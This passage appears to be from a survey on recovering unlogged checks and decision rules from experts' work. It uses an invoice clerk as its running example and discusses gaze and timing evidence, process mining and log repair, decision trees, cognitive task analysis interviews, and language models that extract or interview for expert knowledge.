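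The method assumes that misleading signals don't draw the person's gaze, though the researchers acknowledge that even experts get distracted. This assumption is harder to meet in office software. People generally look at what they click, so if the clerk ticks a box labelled "bank details checked", the gaze map will highlight the box as well as the numbers. Also, if she knows an account number by heart, she may never look at the supplier file.

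### What a pause can mean

Timing is easier to collect than gaze, since every trace with timestamps includes it. People plausibly slow down when they check something, and the robot demonstrations that Chen, Brakel and colleagues studied contained pauses just before difficult movements. But a pause can have many causes, and even a pause for thought is hard to interpret.

Psychologists often model a decision between two answers as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. Let $v$ be the average speed at which the evidence builds up, which is lower for a harder decision, and let $a$ be the threshold, which is higher for a more cautious person. With the noise fixed at 1 and no initial leaning either way, the average decision time and the chance of a correct answer are

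$$T=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av),\qquad P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}$$

A cautious clerk comparing two clearly printed numbers might have $a=2$ and $v=1$. She takes 1.9 seconds on average and is right 98% of the time. A less cautious clerk with a blurred scan might have $a=1.5$ and $v=0.5$. He also takes 1.9 seconds on average, but is right only 82% of the time. We could distinguish the two clerks by their error rates, but golden-path recordings contain no errors.

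Now suppose an analyst wants to know whether the clerk checks at all. Long pauses, of more than three seconds, come before 60% of payments if the clerk checks, and before 20% if the clerk doesn't, because of slow software or an incoming message. Each long pause then triples the odds that the clerk checks, and each short one halves them. After 50 payments with 30 long pauses, the odds have been multiplied by $3^{30}\times 0.5^{20}$, or about 200 million.

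The apparent strength of this evidence depends on knowing the 60% and the 20%, and on treating each pause as independent. A slow computer, for example, could cause long pauses all day. More importantly, the calculation only compares checking with not checking. If a different check, such as comparing the invoice total with the purchase order, takes just as long, no number of pauses will show which of the two a clerk is doing.

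Long pauses can be misleading too. When Jiang and colleagues calculated how long people had actively worked, they left out gaps of more than ten minutes because they assumed the person had stopped working. That method would exclude a twelve-minute call to a supplier about a changed bank account.

Varying the invoices could make pauses more informative. If the clerk takes longer over 22-digit account numbers than 8-digit ones, but no longer over invoices with more items, she is probably reading the account number. If the difference disappears when the supplier file is closed, she is probably comparing the number with the file. This would require a controlled test with many invoices, and no published study appears to have tried it on office recordings. In an ordinary recording, a pause is more useful for choosing which moment to ask her about.

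## Recovering unlogged steps and decision rules with process mining

A screen recording covers a few invoices in detail. The event log in the firm's accounting software may cover every invoice for years, but only in a few lines each. Process mining methods use such logs to work out how people do their work. A long log includes the rare cases that a ten-minute recording would probably miss, such as the 20 invoices that the clerk left unpaid.

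### From five lines to a model

Two of her invoices might appear in the log like this:

| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Receive invoice | 09:02 |
| 101 | Enter details | 09:05 |
| 101 | Pay | 09:07 |
| 102 | Receive invoice | 09:10 |
| 102 | Enter details | 09:12 |

The account numbers matched on invoice 101 and differed on invoice 102. She compared them on each invoice after entering the details, but the software has no event for that comparison.

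Process discovery produces a diagram of the procedure from such a log alone. The α algorithm, one of the earliest methods, uses which activities directly follow each other. "Pay" sometimes comes directly after "Enter details" and never directly before it, so the algorithm draws an arrow from "Enter details" to "Pay". If two activities occurred in both orders, it would treat them as parallel. The result here is a row of three steps. Invoice 102 doesn't fit this diagram because the α algorithm can't represent that a case may skip a step.

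### Unlogged steps that change the order

Wen, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied the copycat problem) extended the algorithm to deal with this in *Mining process models with prime invisible tasks* (2010). They define an invisible task as a step that belongs to the procedure but never appears in the log. It may be the software's decision about where to send a case, work that nobody recorded, or a person's decision to skip or repeat something. In 43 procedures at a Chinese electricity company, they found that about 40% of the steps were routing steps that the software didn't log.

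Their method looks for shortcuts. Write $a\rightarrow b$ if $b$ directly follows $a$ in some case but $a$ never directly follows $b$. There is probably an unlogged step between $a$ and $b$ if the log also contains activities $x$ and $y$, which may be the same activity, such that

$$a\rightarrow b,\qquad a\rightarrow x,\qquad y\rightarrow b,\qquad x\text{ never directly follows }y$$

Two further conditions exclude activities that run in parallel. Suppose the software logs when the clerk opens the supplier file, and she opens it only for some invoices. "Pay" then sometimes follows "Enter details" directly and sometimes comes after "Open file", so the method adds an unlogged step that lets a case skip "Open file". If she sometimes enters the details twice before paying, the method adds an unlogged step that leads back to "Enter details". The repeat suggests that she checked her typing and found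 a mistake, although the log doesn't show what she looked at.

The same reasoning works on the unpaid invoices. Wen and colleagues recommend adding an artificial "End" event to every case. After that, 980 invoices go from "Enter details" to "Pay" to "End", and 20 go straight from "Enter details" to "End". The method adds an unlogged step that skips the payment, which identifies the clerk's stopping point. It doesn't recover her stop rule, because the order of events contains no information about account numbers. *RapidProM*, a 2017 paper on process-mining software, has a similar diagram for fines, in which an invisible activity lets a case skip "Payment", but the diagram doesn't explain why some people didn't pay.

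Wen and colleagues point out that no mining algorithm can detect an unlogged step that doesn't affect the order of the logged ones. A log of only the 980 payments would therefore produce a diagram with no check in it.

On 96 artificial logs, the new method always produced a diagram that could reproduce every case. The α algorithm did so only for the four logs without invisible tasks. Each log had fewer than 30 cases and was built to contain every direct succession the procedure allowed. The method also succeeded on ten real logs from a Chinese company's handling of engineering documents. But a diagram can reproduce a log perfectly even if its inferred steps don't match anything people did, so these results don't measure how often the method finds a real check. Later work, such as *Enhancing model quality and scalability for mining business processes with invisible tasks* (Sungkono, Sarno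 and colleagues, 2023), has tried to handle larger logs and more complicated choices.

### Cases that never finish

An unpaid invoice may be one the clerk hasn't processed yet, rather than one the clerk decided to stop. Suppose the analyst exports the log on 30 June, when 40 recent invoices are still pending. Only 20 of the 60 unpaid invoices in the log are then stops. If the clerk normally pays within a week, leaving out invoices less than a month old would remove most of the 40 pending ones. Some of the remaining unpaid invoices may be duplicates or bills that the supplier withdrew.

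Logging the reason would settle this. The electricity company's procedure for changing design drawings starts with a request and an audit, and ends there if the audit result is negative. The software logs the audit as a task, so the record of an abandoned request includes the check that came just before it ended. The accounting software could similarly log an event such as "On hold: account number differs".

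Analysts often remove unfinished cases before they begin the analysis. Pegoraro and van der Aalst (2019), in *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining*, explain that the usual way to deal with missing data is to filter out the affected cases, and that several cleaning methods treat infrequent behaviour as noise. A filter that dropped any path taken by fewer than 5% of cases would delete all 20 stops. Lu, Chen and Poon (2022), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Repairing Missing Activity Labels in Event Logs*, followed an earlier study in removing every case with only one or two events from a hospital billing log. This was reasonable because they wanted to predict an activity from its neighbours. The same rule would remove invoice 102 from the clerk's log and keep invoice 101.

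### Putting missing events back

Log repair uses a model of the procedure to add events that should have been logged. *Repairing Event Logs Using Stochastic Process Models* (Rogge-Solti, Mans and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a patient who leaves an operating room but has no record of entering it. The patient must have entered, so the method inserts the event and estimates its time.

The method finds missing steps by replaying each case alongside the model, a procedure called alignment. When the model requires a step that isn't in the log, the method adds it. If several paths fit, it weighs them by how often cases take each one and by an expert's estimate of how likely staff are to forget to log an event. It then uses typical durations to estimate when the added step happened.

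Suppose the model says that after entering an invoice, the clerk compares the numbers (20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10) and then approves the payment (40 seconds, standard deviation 20). The log shows 80 seconds between entry and payment, which is 20 more than expected. The more variable step takes a larger share of the excess, so the best estimate for the length of the comparison is

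$$20+\frac{10^2}{10^2+20^2}\times(80-60)=24\text{ seconds}$$

with a standard deviation of about 9 seconds. This looks like a measurement, but the method would give the same answer for a colleague who spent the 80 seconds reading email.

Rogge-Solti and colleagues tested the method by deleting events at random and trying to restore them. On 1,000 simulated cases, it could restore the right activities with around 30% of events missing, though not always in the right order. They also tested it on records of operations at a Dutch hospital, using only the 570 of 1,310 that fitted the model completely. The method restored the sequence well because most of the steps are compulsory and always come in the same order. If a model is purely sequential, a single surviving event is enough to reconstruct the case. The restored times were less accurate, partly because some durations varied so much.

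The method could not restore a single optional step that had left no trace, such as giving a patient antibiotics before the operation. It would likewise fail to restore a hidden check that is optional in the model. If the check is compulsory in the model, the method inserts it before every payment, including those where the clerk skipped it in a hurry.

A model is still needed even with better timing information. In *Inferring Unobserved Events in Systems with Shared Resources and Queues* (2021), Fahland, Denisov and van der Aalst study airport baggage systems, where sensors record only some of a bag's journey. Bags on a conveyor belt can't overtake one another, so if one bag reaches the end of a belt before another, it must also have been ahead at the unrecorded points along the way. Combining such constraints with the minimum time for each stretch gives an earliest and a latest time for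 every missing event.

In simulations of normal running, the average error in these times was under 5% of the minimum time for the steps involved. When belts stopped unexpectedly, this error grew in proportion to the length of the stoppage, but the error in the estimated number of bags per minute stayed at 4% or less. The method needs a model of the route and another of the machines and queues. Fahland and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions, such as each step using at most one machine and one queue, don't hold for business processes in general. In an office, for example, a clerk can put an invoice aside and return to it later.

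In an office, timestamps can still rule out a check between two steps, even when they can't confirm one. If the clerk enters an invoice at 09:12:00 and pays it at 09:12:02, she can't have made a ten-second comparison in between.

Lu and colleagues trained a neural network on the log itself, without a process model. They blanked out the names of some activities and trained the network to predict them from the five events before, the five events after, and the person or machine responsible. With 100 to 300 names missing from a large log, it restored more than 99% of them. With 10 to 40% missing, its success rate ranged from 78% on records of sepsis patients to 99% on hospital billing. In a factory log with 40% of the names missing, including the person or machine responsible raised the success rate from 50% to 93%.

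The network was given blank rows that showed where an activity was missing, and other rows that named the same activity. A hidden check leaves neither in the log. The clerk's log, for example, has no blank row between "Enter details" and "Pay", and no row called "Compare account numbers". Lu and colleagues suggest finding unknown gaps by looking for unusual successions of events, but in this log "Pay" usually comes directly after "Enter details".

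*Improving Documentation by Repairing Event Logs*, a companion paper to the hospital study, proposes showing the inserted events to staff and asking whether they forgot to record them. That seems safer than training on the repaired log, because the clerk can say she didn't make the comparison.

### Fitting a rule to each branch

Decision mining looks for the reasons cases take different paths. *Decision mining in business processes* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2006) treats each branching point in a discovered model as a classification problem. Each past case is an example, and the task is to predict the path it took from the data logged before that point. The method fits a decision tree, which divides the cases by one condition at a time, such as whether the amount is above 500. The conditions along each branch of the tree can then be read together as a rule.

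In their example, an insurance company gives some claims a full check and others a shorter one. The tree recovers the rule that a claim gets the full check if it is above 500 and the customer has a normal policy. For the later decision to pay or reject the claim, the tree's rule is that the company pays when the status is "approved". This is correct but not very informative, because an employee set the status while evaluating the claim and the log doesn't include what the employee looked at. Rozinat and van der Aalst note that someone still has to judge what a data field means and whether it is relevant.

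On the clerk's 1,000 invoices, the tree has to explain 20 stops. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is before anyone asks a question. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the clerk's decisions have much less because she nearly always pays:

$$H=-(0.02\log_2 0.02+0.98\log_2 0.98)\approx 0.141\text{ bits}$$

A question's information gain is the average amount by which it reduces this figure. If the log records whether the accounts match, one question separates the 20 stops from the 980 payments. No uncertainty remains, so the gain is the full 0.141 bits, and the tree has recovered the stop rule.

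Without that field, the tree can only use the other fields in the log. If none of them is related to the stops, it will pay every invoice. Otherwise, it may use them as a substitute. Suppose that 12 of the invoices are above 9,000 euros and come from new suppliers, and that 8 of the 20 stops happen to be among them. Splitting off these 12 gives a gain of about 0.037 bits. The tree now stops all 12, 4 of them wrongly, and still pays the other 12 bad invoices. Its accuracy rises from 98% to 98.4%, so the analyst might think that this is the clerk's rule, even though it would pay any fraudulent invoice of 9,000 euros or less.

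A field can have the highest possible gain just because its value is different for every invoice. Splitting by invoice number puts each invoice in its own group, which leaves no uncertainty. The gain is 0.141 bits, the same as for the true rule. C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the split itself. The match field then scores $0.141/0.141=1$, and the invoice number scores $0.141/\log_2 1000\approx 0.014$.

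### Both numbers but no comparison

A log may well contain the account numbers from both the invoice and the supplier file but no field recording whether they match. An ordinary decision tree can't compare the two numbers as the clerk does, because it tests one field at a time against a fixed value, as in "amount above 500".

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021), in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, tested this kind of rule on 2,000 simulated workpieces from a factory. A workpiece passes inspection if each of three measurements lies between a minimum and a maximum, which makes six conditions. The log contained the measurements, the limits and the result. The researchers compared an ordinary decision tree, an older tool, BranchMiner, and their own extended tree, which first creates a new field for every comparison between two existing ones.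 They also tested all three on a real log of loan applications, assuming that customers accept a loan only if the bank offers at least the amount requested.

| Method | Accuracy, workpieces | True conditions found | Accuracy, loans | Assumed loan condition found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 100% | 0 of 6 | 72% | No |
| BranchMiner | 98.7% | 1 of 6 | 70% | No |
| Extended tree | 100% | 6 of 6 | 73% | Yes |

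The ordinary tree classified every test workpiece correctly without finding any of the true conditions. It learned fixed limits close to those on the drawing, such as a first measurement between 19.5 and 80.5, which would fail for a part with different tolerances. On the loans, BranchMiner's entire rule was that the customer's credit score differs from the monthly cost. The extended tree found the assumed condition, but its F1 score of 0.25 implies that only about one in seven conditions in its rule was relevant.

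The workpiece test comes close to measuring the recovery of a hidden check. The comparison left no event in the log, and the researchers knew the true rule, so they could count how much of it each method found. By contrast, the log repair experiments measured the recovery of steps that a model or the rest of the log already contained. The workpieces were simulated, though, and the data included both sides of every comparison, so the test doesn't show how well the methods would recover a check that a person made from memory or from a paper list.

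For the clerk, the extended tree would create a field for "invoice account equals supplier account" and use it to find her rule. But twelve numeric fields form 66 pairs, and six ways of comparing each pair give 396 new fields, some of which may fit 20 stops by chance. The method also accepts only numbers, and many account numbers include letters. Even when an account number is all digits, the usual floating-point format is accurate to only about 15 of them, so two 22-digit accounts that differ only in the last two digits could appear identical.

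Rules also change, and *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) describes a method that updates them as new cases arrive. It monitors the rules' accuracy, the data fields involved and how often cases take each branch. A change in branch frequency could reveal that a check has lapsed. If 2% of invoices normally end in a stop, the chance of seeing no stops in 200 invoices is about 1.8% ($0.98^{200}$), so a run that long would be a good reason to ask whether the clerk has stopped comparing the numbers or someone else has taken over her work.

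### Comparing the log with the written procedure

Conformance checking looks for cases that deviate from a model of how the work should go. The model can come from a written procedure. *Pragmos* (2026) presents an agentic system that builds such a model from a text description in several steps, ending with a search for tasks that people may skip. Experts can inspect and change each intermediate version. If the firm's manual mentions comparing account numbers, the model should include that step, even though the log doesn't.

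An alignment of the clerk's log with this model will show a missing comparison before each of the 980 payments. It will show the same for a colleague who never makes the comparison. The analyst could treat the comparison as an invisible task, but then both would appear to follow the procedure perfectly. Either way, the result depends on how the analyst set up the model, not on whether anyone made the comparison. The alignment does list the steps that the manual requires but the log never contains, and each of these may be a hidden check.

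If both account numbers are in the log, the analyst can test the stop rule itself by counting payments where the numbers differ. A clerk who always compares them will have no such payments, while one who sometimes skips the comparison will probably have a few. The analyst can therefore tell whose payments are good examples without anyone observing the comparison.

Sometimes the log contains an event for the check, such as a tick in the "bank details checked" box, but the check may not have taken place. Pegoraro and van der Aalst's method lets an analyst mark such an event as uncertain and then calculate the best and worst possible conformance. For 980 ticked payments, the number without a real check is between 0 and 980, so the ticks alone don't justify reporting full compliance. If a review of a sample suggests that 90% of the ticks were genuine, the expected number without a real check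 is 98.

Their method also covers records that began on paper, which often give a date but no time. If the clerk phoned a supplier and paid the invoice on the same day, the log can't show which she did first.

### Adding what happened on the desktop

Task mining applies process-mining methods to a record of what people do on their computers, such as opening windows, copying text and filling in fields. It could supply some of what the accounting log lacks. "Open supplier file" might appear as an event, and the two account numbers might be available from the on-screen windows.

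Desktop events have no case number, so the software first has to work out which clicks belong to which invoice. Task Model Induction showed that a language model can group mixed activities well. If the analyst then joins the groups to the accounting log by invoice number, each row has the numbers the clerk could see and the decision she made. An extended decision tree could recover her rule from this table if the table includes some mismatched invoices.

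Small errors in reading text from documents can make a decision tree learn the wrong rule. Suppose the account number on each invoice comes from a scanned image, and the software reads each digit correctly 99.9% of the time. For a 22-digit number, the chance of at least one error is about 2.2% ($1-0.999^{22}$). About 21 of the 980 good invoices would seem to have the wrong account number, in addition to the 20 that really do. The clerk paid 21 of these 41 invoices and stopped 20, so a tree that followed the majority would learn to pay when the numbers differ. Comparing those 41 scans by eye before fitting the tree would remove the false mismatches.

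## Asking experts about checks they no longer notice

The clerk might be able to explain in one sentence a pause that can't be interpreted from the logs, and asking her is cheaper than fitting an eye tracker. But she has compared account numbers thousands of times, and people tend to leave out parts when they describe something they have done that often. How much she leaves out depends partly on how the interviewer asks.

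### Why practice hides a check

The best-known description of the problem is Michael Polanyi's remark in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend among a thousand strangers but can't say which features they went by.

Psychologists later described how people can also lose the ability to explain a task as they practise it. A trainee clerk is told to open the supplier file, find the account number, read it in groups of four digits and compare each group with the invoice. She can recite these steps because she has to keep them in mind as she works. With repetition, they merge into a routine that starts when she sees an invoice and needs little attention, which is called automaticity. She works faster and can think about something else, but she no longer has the separate steps in mind when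 someone asks about them. A check that finds nothing wrong is probably especially easy to forget, because nothing memorable follows it.

An interviewer is more likely to recover a routine whose steps have merged with practice than a skill like face recognition. If the clerk learned the comparison as a list of steps, the right questions may help her separate them again. If she sometimes stops because an invoice "looks wrong", she may never have had words for what she noticed, and the interviewer will need to show her examples.

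### What surgeons leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured such omissions for a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it at the University of Southern California in 2010. The same experts then did a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview designed to draw out the judgements and decisions behind visible actions. They described the procedure unaided before the interviewer prompted them.

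To count omitted steps, the researchers compared the transcripts of the teaching sessions with a "gold standard" list of 46 steps drawn up from interviews with three more surgeons.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted while teaching | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions on the list. In the later interviews, they described 44% of all 46 steps unprompted and 66% after prompting, so about a third were still missing. These percentages combine all three kinds of step, so they don't show how many of the missing decisions the prompts recovered.

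The sample is small: three experts could each have mentioned five decisions, 15 in total, and they missed about 11. If each had mentioned one more, the omission rate would have been 53% instead of 73%. The list may also have gaps, since it would lack any step that the other three surgeons all forgot. But surgeons differ in how they work, and a step that one of the experts never performs would still count as an omission.

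Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found a similar omission rate for another emergency operation, inserting a shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the operation without a structured interview left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The structured interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate, but only one surgeon, chosen at random, was interviewed this way, so some of the difference could be due to that surgeon.

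Interviewing several people should help. If each prompted interview recovered a random 66% of the steps, three interviews would recover 96% ($1-0.34^3$). But experts probably don't forget at random, because a step that has become automatic for one has probably become automatic for the others. And in a small firm, the clerk may be the only person who pays the invoices, which leaves nobody else to interview.

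### Three ways to interview an expert

In thinking aloud, the expert says whatever goes through her mind while she does the task. The interviewer doesn't ask for explanations and speaks only to remind her to keep talking. An analyst then transcribes the recording and marks each place where she reads, compares or decides something. The clerk might mutter, "ending 4471, 4471, fine", which shows that she made a comparison and what she compared. The makers of commercial recorders also encourage narration, but they want the user to explain the task to the software, and people explaining something may say what they think a listener needs.

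While thinking aloud, the clerk may not mention a comparison they make out of habit, and may not come across a case where the stop rule applies. If 2% of invoices have a mismatch and the clerk processes 60 in an hour, there is a 30% chance that none of the 60 has a mismatch ($0.98^{60}$).

The critical decision method starts from a past case instead. Gary Klein and two colleagues published it in 1989 after using it with firefighters. Koh, Koedinger and colleagues (2015), in *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews*, summarise a later guide that divides the interview into four phases. With the clerk, they might go like this:

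1. Choose a difficult case in which her skill mattered, such as the last invoice she refused to pay.
2. Go through the case again in more detail and build a timeline.
3. At each decision, ask what she noticed and what else she could have done.
4. Ask how her decision would have changed if the facts had been different.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides a shorter version, the recent case walkthrough, with a form for the interviewer to fill in. The expert describes her most recent problem and corrects the interviewer's timeline. For each entry, the interviewer asks what information she needed, where she got it and what she did with it. These questions could get the clerk past "I saw it was wrong" to explaining that she compared the number on the invoice with the number in the supplier file. But if the interviewer asks about her most recent invoice instead of her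 most recent problem, there is a 98% chance that she will describe a payment.

Applied cognitive task analysis is a set of three simplified methods for people who haven't studied cognitive psychology. Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published it in 1998, and *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) looks back on how people have used it since. The first method is the task diagram, in which the expert divides the job into a few large steps and points out the ones that need judgement. The second is the knowledge audit, a list of questions used to collect examples of expert skill. In Hoffman's version, the interviewer asks the expert about a time when she noticed something wrong and a time when the data suggested one thing but she judged otherwise. The third is the simulation interview, in which the expert works through a realistic case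 and explains how she would interpret and handle each event.

Interviewers have tacit skills too. Koh and colleagues studied eight recorded interviews between one experienced interviewer and six biologists, and sorted the interviewer's 473 responses by purpose. Most often (171 times), the interviewer rephrased the expert's answer so that the expert could correct it. The interviewer asked 68 times how the expert chose between options, but asked for a list of the options only 19 times.

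The interviewer asked some follow-up questions when experts used verbs such as "determine", "identify" and "decide", which often stood for a decision the expert hadn't explained. If the clerk says "then I determine whether it's OK to pay", the interviewer should ask what would make it not OK, and keep asking until the answer has the form "if this, then that". The interviewer also challenged experts with a plausible but incomplete summary of what they had said. For the clerk, this could be "So once you've typed in the amount, you just pay it?" Experts can easily correct such a summary, and the correction may contain the missing check. Koh and colleagues described these techniques but didn't test whether they recover more steps.

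### Questions for the clerk

The questions below adapt these methods to the invoices.

| What the interviewer wants to find out | Question |
|---|---|
| What she looks at | "Take an invoice you paid this morning. What had you looked at by the time you clicked Pay?" |
| Where the information comes from | "If I closed the supplier file, what could you no longer tell?" |
| The stop rule | "Which invoice did you last leave unpaid, and what was different about it?" |
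| Where the rule ends | "What if only the last two digits had been different? What if the supplier had emailed you about a new bank?" |
| What happens after a stop | "Who did you tell, and what would have let you pay it?" |
| Checks that she takes for granted | "What would a new colleague get wrong here?" |

The interviewer should wait until the clerk mentions the account number herself before asking about its digits. If the interviewer starts with "Do you compare the account numbers?", a clerk who never does may be tempted to say yes.

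An expert who denies using a check can also be mistaken. In *Do expert surgeons use mental skills to improve their surgical performance?*, one surgeon denied using any mental skills, then described routinely using several to prepare and to stay calm. The researchers suggest that the surgeon may not have known the term, or may have used the skills without noticing. Similarly, a clerk who says she has no "verification controls" may still describe one when she talks about yesterday's invoices.

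### When surgeons slow down

An expert who works automatically still has to notice when to stop working that way. *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010) examines how surgeons make this change. The researchers interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and spent 147 hours watching five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons perform 29 operations.

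The surgeons moved into a more effortful state in four ways. In the most extreme, "stopping", they halted the operation. In the mildest, "fine-tuning", they carried on while paying attention to some small event. Moulton and colleagues also describe "drifting", in which a surgeon stays on autopilot when the situation requires more care. They found that drifting led to errors and near misses. According to a passage from the paper quoted by HealthLeaders Media, an error is often the only evidence of drifting.

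The clerk's trace has the same blind spot, because it doesn't show whether she was fine-tuning or drifting when she paid a good invoice.

*'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), a second paper from the same interviews, distinguishes the moments when surgeons plan to slow down from those when something unexpected makes them do so. A surgeon may know before the operation that a certain blood vessel will need care, or may find during it that a tumour is stuck to the surrounding tissue. Interviewers can ask about planned moments directly, for example, "Which invoices do you already know you'll look at twice?" To ask about unplanned ones, they need a case in which something unexpected happened.

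One way to identify checks that experts no longer notice is to show them a recorded case. St-Martin (2014), in *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, played edited videos of six gallbladder removals to ten surgeons, each of whom had performed more than 250 such operations. The surgeons thought aloud as if they were watching in the operating room. This brought out many slowing-down moments, including some that an observer would struggle to see. For instance, a surgeon may spot a structure that must not be cut and steer around it without any visible sign in the hand movements.

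Because everyone watched the same videos, their answers could also be compared. The ten experienced surgeons agreed closely on some moments of concern but varied considerably overall, and St-Martin suggests that there may be no single "gold standard" of judgement. Similarly, one clerk's answers may not be the rule that the whole office should follow. Someone will have to compare them with her colleagues' answers and the written policy to decide what the rule should be.

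### Can people report their own reasons?

A fluent answer may still be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

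This suggests that the clerk's account could be wrong in two ways. She may say she always compares the account numbers, as a careful clerk would, even if she sometimes doesn't. Or she may have refused an invoice mainly because the supplier was new, and noticed the wrong number only when she looked for a reason.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the value of a report depends on what the person has to do to produce it. People can usually report what they are attending to now or were attending to a moment ago, but they can't report something they never attended to. If asked why they did something, or what they generally do, they may have to work out an answer instead of remembering one. On this view, the shoppers had nothing to report because they had never thought about the position of the stockings.

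The two positions disagree less about the clerk than they first seem to, since both give an interviewer reason to distrust answers to "Why did you pay that one?" and to ask "What were you looking at just then?" instead, as soon as possible. Reading two long numbers takes attention, so she can probably report doing it if someone asks at once. Ericsson and Simon's argument gives less reason to expect she can report a comparison that has become a quick glance, because their argument depends on attention, which automaticity removes.

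When an interview has to wait, a recording can jog the expert's memory. White, Braund and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Inside the Expert's Head*, fitted four experienced trauma doctors with eye-tracking glasses during ten resuscitations. Within a week of each case, the doctor watched the video, which marked where he had been looking, and said what he had been thinking. All four said this helped uncover parts of their thinking they had been unaware of.

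That is the doctors' own opinion, and a doctor could also have made up a thought while watching. White and colleagues note that experts' memories of their thinking are often skewed and incomplete, and they didn't compare the method with an interview without the video. But the marker limits what someone can invent. If the marker rests on the supplier file for two seconds, the clerk did look there, and the interviewer only has to ask why. If the event log shows whether she has paid any mismatched invoices, the interviewer can also check her account against it.

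### Steps that a model drew from tutors' replies

Perhaps a language model can explain what experts do, so that they don't have to. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 dataset of 700 short conversations with children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ends with a mistake by the child, followed by a novice tutor's real reply and the reply an expert would have given.

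The creators of the dataset had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the best that experts could articulate. They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. In one variation, the model had to produce exactly three steps, and in another, it received no conversations.

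They tested each set of steps in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o used the steps to respond to mistakes in 122 new conversations. In the second, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring wrote five replies each, 357 of them after reading one of the sets of steps and 99 without guidance. GPT-4o then scored all the replies from 0 to 10, averaging how useful and how caring they were. For the model's replies, the average also included how human they sounded.

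| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: average gap below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three steps articulated by experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from conversations, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The steps in the bottom row did significantly better than the experts' own steps in both tests. Without the conversations, the model's steps did about as well as the experts', so the conversations evidently helped. The main pattern held when another company's model did the scoring, and when two of Anthropic's 2025 models ran the first experiment from start to finish. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, didn't benefit from the steps it extracted.

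The model's steps improved on the experts' mostly in tone. For the novices, the difference in caring was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant for either the novices or the model's replies. One of the model's steps told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which is easy to follow, while the experts' framework listed encouragement as one of about ten strategies to choose from. Part of the advantage may therefore come from giving a concrete instruction instead of a list of options, and an editor could have rewritten the experts' list as instructions.

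General advice did nearly as well as the steps from the conversations. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o two sets of tips from American college websites on how to correct students in any subject. The overall scores did not differ significantly from those with the steps, although the steps made the replies more useful, by 0.40 and 0.60 points.

The score may also be a poor measure of expertise. The expert tutors' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without guidance. When eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.71 overall but at only 0.54 for usefulness.

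The study shows that a model can turn recorded behaviour into guidance that people find easy to use. It is much weaker evidence that a model can recover checks and stops, because the clerk's clicks don't record her comparison in the way a tutor's words show kindness. The model also had 320 conversations to work from, all of which ended with a mistake. Collecting 320 mismatched invoices from the clerk would mean recording about 16,000 ordinary ones.

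A missed stop would also barely change an average score. Suppose one child in 50 says something that should make a tutor stop and call a parent. If the tutor carried on and scored 0 instead of 8 on that conversation, the average over all 50 would fall by only 0.16 points. That is less than the 0.25-point lead that the best steps had over the experts' steps in GPT-4o's replies.

### Models as interviewers

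A model could instead interview the expert, which would make interviews cheap enough to hold after every recording, while the expert still remembers the case.

In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested model-led interviews on the related problem of finding out what a customer wants from a website but hasn't said. Their interviewer, OntoAgent, first builds a tree of topics from descriptions of earlier websites. The tree runs from broad aspects, such as content and style, down to details, such as how to sort search results. Before each question, OntoAgent picks the unexplored detail that seems most relevant to the conversation so far.

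In 101 simulated interviews, OntoAgent uncovered 69% of the unstated requirements, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. GPT-5.1 without special instructions found 13%, and adding only the tree raised this to 41%. The plain model almost never asked about style, while OntoAgent found 55% of the style requirements. A model that chats freely seems to skip whole topics, and giving it a list of topics corrects much of this. A tree for invoices might have branches for the supplier, the amount, the approval and the bank details, with a question under each about what would make the clerk stop.

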